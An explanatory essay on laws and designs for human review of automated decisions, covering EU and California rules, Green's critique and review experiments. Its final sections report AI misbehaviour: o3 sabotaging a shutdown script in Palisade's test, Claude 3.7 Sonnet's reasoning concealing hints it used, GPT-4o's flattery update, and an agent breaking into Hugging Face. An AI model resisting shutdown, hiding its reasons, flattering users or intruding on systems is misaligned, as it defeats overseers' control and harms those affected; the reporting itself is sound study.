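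The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. *Article 14* forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The benefit depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16% of them, but if the second person simply agrees with the first, the figure stays at 40%. National or EU law can waive the requirement, if two checks are deemed disproportionate, for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among those most likely to use such systems.

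### Couriers and drivers

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The platform must employ enough people with the competence and authority to override its software, and may not dismiss or otherwise punish them for doing so. This should reduce the fear of getting into trouble for an override, which is one reason people defer to machines.

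A worker who loses her account must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Most of these rights also cover people who are genuinely self-employed, so a platform cannot avoid them by proving that a worker is not an employee.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers can't always tell whether software or a person removed them, but the number cleared suggests that a careful check beforehand could prevent many mistakes. A hurried check might not, yet an employee who approves 300 suspensions a day, at about a minute and a half each, would still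 technically comply with a rule that a human must decide.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and few did. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. On 4 December the Hungarian news site 444, relying on an EUobserver survey, added Lithuania. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists the same four but also relies on EUobserver, so it doesn't independently confirm the count. A few other countries had adopted parts of the directive, while eight, including Germany, had not published a draft.

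The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in adopting the platform work directive, and the court can fine them. A law passed on time may still not be generous to workers. *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (ERR News, 2026) reports that Estonia's minister said his country would adopt the directive at the minimum required level.

### California's law on dismissals

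On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee in writing that it has done so. If that person can't corroborate the system's output, the employer may not use it.

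However, the reviewer may use the same data as the software. Suppose a warehouse scanner misses half of a worker's parcels and the software flags her as slow. A reviewer who looks at the scanner's records will conclude that the software was right. According to the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required an independent investigation, which would have been more likely to expose the fault.

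National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the Act does not define "primarily relies". An employer that claims to have relied only partly on the software does not have to give the employee a review or a notice. To counter this, the Act puts the burden of proof on the employer once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check costs $200 of a manager's time, an employer that considered only this penalty would skip the check unless the chance of getting caught was above 40%. The real deterrent is somewhat stronger, because public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

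The law covers fewer people than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill also covered hiring and independent contractors. The new law therefore does not protect applicants whom software rejects or drivers who work as contractors.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that rules like these can make matters worse. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". The policies generally assume that officials can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which most of the research he reviewed contradicts.

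Green also argues that such rules make bad systems seem legitimate. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm, reassure the public that an official reviews every case, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The public may well accept the reassurance, since Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated an official only slightly lower for usually just following a machine.

A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's first point. In the experiment, reported in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests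 that some reviewers need clearer instructions about when to override the AI, as well as better judgement.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt one. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. But decisions by unaided officials face no such test, so the requirement could delay a machine that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Green's argument is also weaker against review meant to give people a hearing or reveal a sudden fault, as long as nobody presents that review as a reliable check on accuracy.

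### Designs that might make review work

One answer to Green is to change how reviewers work, most simply by having them record their own decision before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in meals. The designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing its advice and reasons. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

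Making people decide before they see a machine's advice can also leave them too reluctant to accept it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is very accurate, the harm from rejecting more correct advice could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

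Giving people more time to decide may also help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people moved further from an AI's wrong answers when they had longer to think. The researchers then gave people more time on cases where the AI was unsure of its answer. An office with a fixed number of staff could do the same, but this would not protect against mistakes the AI makes with confidence.

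A third design is to plant errors for people to catch, as airports do by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the computer's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Planted errors also measure how well review works. Suppose an office slips 100 wrong recommendations into an official's cases and removes them before they affect anyone. If she catches 30, her true catch rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. The office would also need cases in which it knows the machine is right, to measure how often she wrongly overrides it.

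Without such figures, readers can't tell from a published override rate whether officials are catching the machine's errors. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 claims with a machine that is wrong in 200 of them, and each overrides 200 recommendations. The first office overrides exactly the wrong ones, while the second picks cases at random and catches about four of them. Both would publish a rate of 2%. If managers set a target for overrides, officials could meet it by overriding cases at random. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether publishing these rates improves decisions.

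The last design has people periodically work without the machine to keep their skills. The best evidence for it comes from aviation. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. The study compared existing groups, so it doesn't prove that scheduled practice would restore a lost skill.

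Officials who practise on real cases without the machine will make more mistakes if the machine is more accurate than they are. If it is right 95% of the time and officials alone 85%, working without it for a tenth of the year would add about 100 wrong decisions per 10,000. An office could avoid most of these errors by having officials decide a random tenth of claims unaided and then compare their answers with the machine's before any decision takes effect. This would take some staff time, but it would give officials practice, show how accurate they and the machine are, and reveal faults early. The design is reasonable to try, but the tests so far are mostly short experiments with invented tasks, and none shows that reviewers stay alert for years.

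### What administrative law would let a machine decide

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to US administrative law for lessons on delegating to machines. He writes about using AI to govern AI and calls his analysis preliminary, but much of it would also apply to a benefits office that delegates decisions to machines.

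The first lesson is about the limits on what a legislature may hand over. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and must say so very explicitly if it wants the agency to settle a major question. Caputo suggests that people should likewise make decisions on matters such as the military use of autonomous AI themselves, or at least supervise those decisions closely. He would let an AI propose how a company divides its safety testing, as long as it explains its choices and a person approves any large change. By the same reasoning, a benefits office might let software check whether a claim is complete, but not let it decide what counts as hardship.

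Someone can supervise an expert without being able to judge whether the expert is right. A court that doesn't understand an agency's technical decision can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than ones it made up afterwards. People whom a new rule would affect can also comment on it before the agency adopts it.

How much checking a case deserves depends on what is at stake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court weighed what a person stood to lose, how much extra procedures would reduce mistakes, and what they would cost the government. If reviewing a refusal costs £10, and two in every 100 reviews correct a mistake that would have cost the claimant £1,000, each review prevents an average loss of £20 and is worth its cost.

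The comparison is weakest on the requirement to give true reasons. Caputo hopes that people will be able to inspect a model's written reasoning and internal workings, and so learn more about why it acted than a court can learn about why an agency did. But when Anthropic slipped hints into test questions in 2025, the written reasoning of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may differ, but an office that requires its software to give reasons should also test whether they are the real ones, for instance by rerunning cases with one detail changed.

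### What developers tell their models

Laws mostly govern the organisations that use machines, but developers also write rules for how their models should behave, including when people treat them as authorities. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revises periodically.

The constitution says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name. The Model Spec says that, by default, models should not mislead users by lying or deliberately withholding something important. A rule about sincere questions does little for people who don't think to ask, such as the job applicants to whom Luna did not disclose that it was an AI. The AI Act goes further, because Article 50 requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they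 are AI, unless it is obvious.

Under both documents, models should also respect people's own judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to accept reliance a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. By that standard, the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied include some failures, since users who had acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts often regretted it. Those conversations took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can only serve as a baseline for measuring its effect.

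In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, even though the company's rules already prohibited this. The written rule had little effect while the training rewarded flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues later warned of the same danger.

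The constitution gives especially high priority to human control. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse it, but it should not resist legitimate oversight by lying, sabotaging work or trying to escape. The Model Spec likewise says that models should not adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. In a May 2025 test of this kind of behaviour, the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a script would soon shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. The task was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

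The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted against the aim of human control, and it did so on real systems rather than in a laboratory puzzle. But OpenAI had deliberately made the agent less likely to refuse, so the incident is weak evidence about how well the company's ordinary models follow the Model Spec. It is stronger evidence that a developer's rules for a model cannot replace limits on what the model can do.
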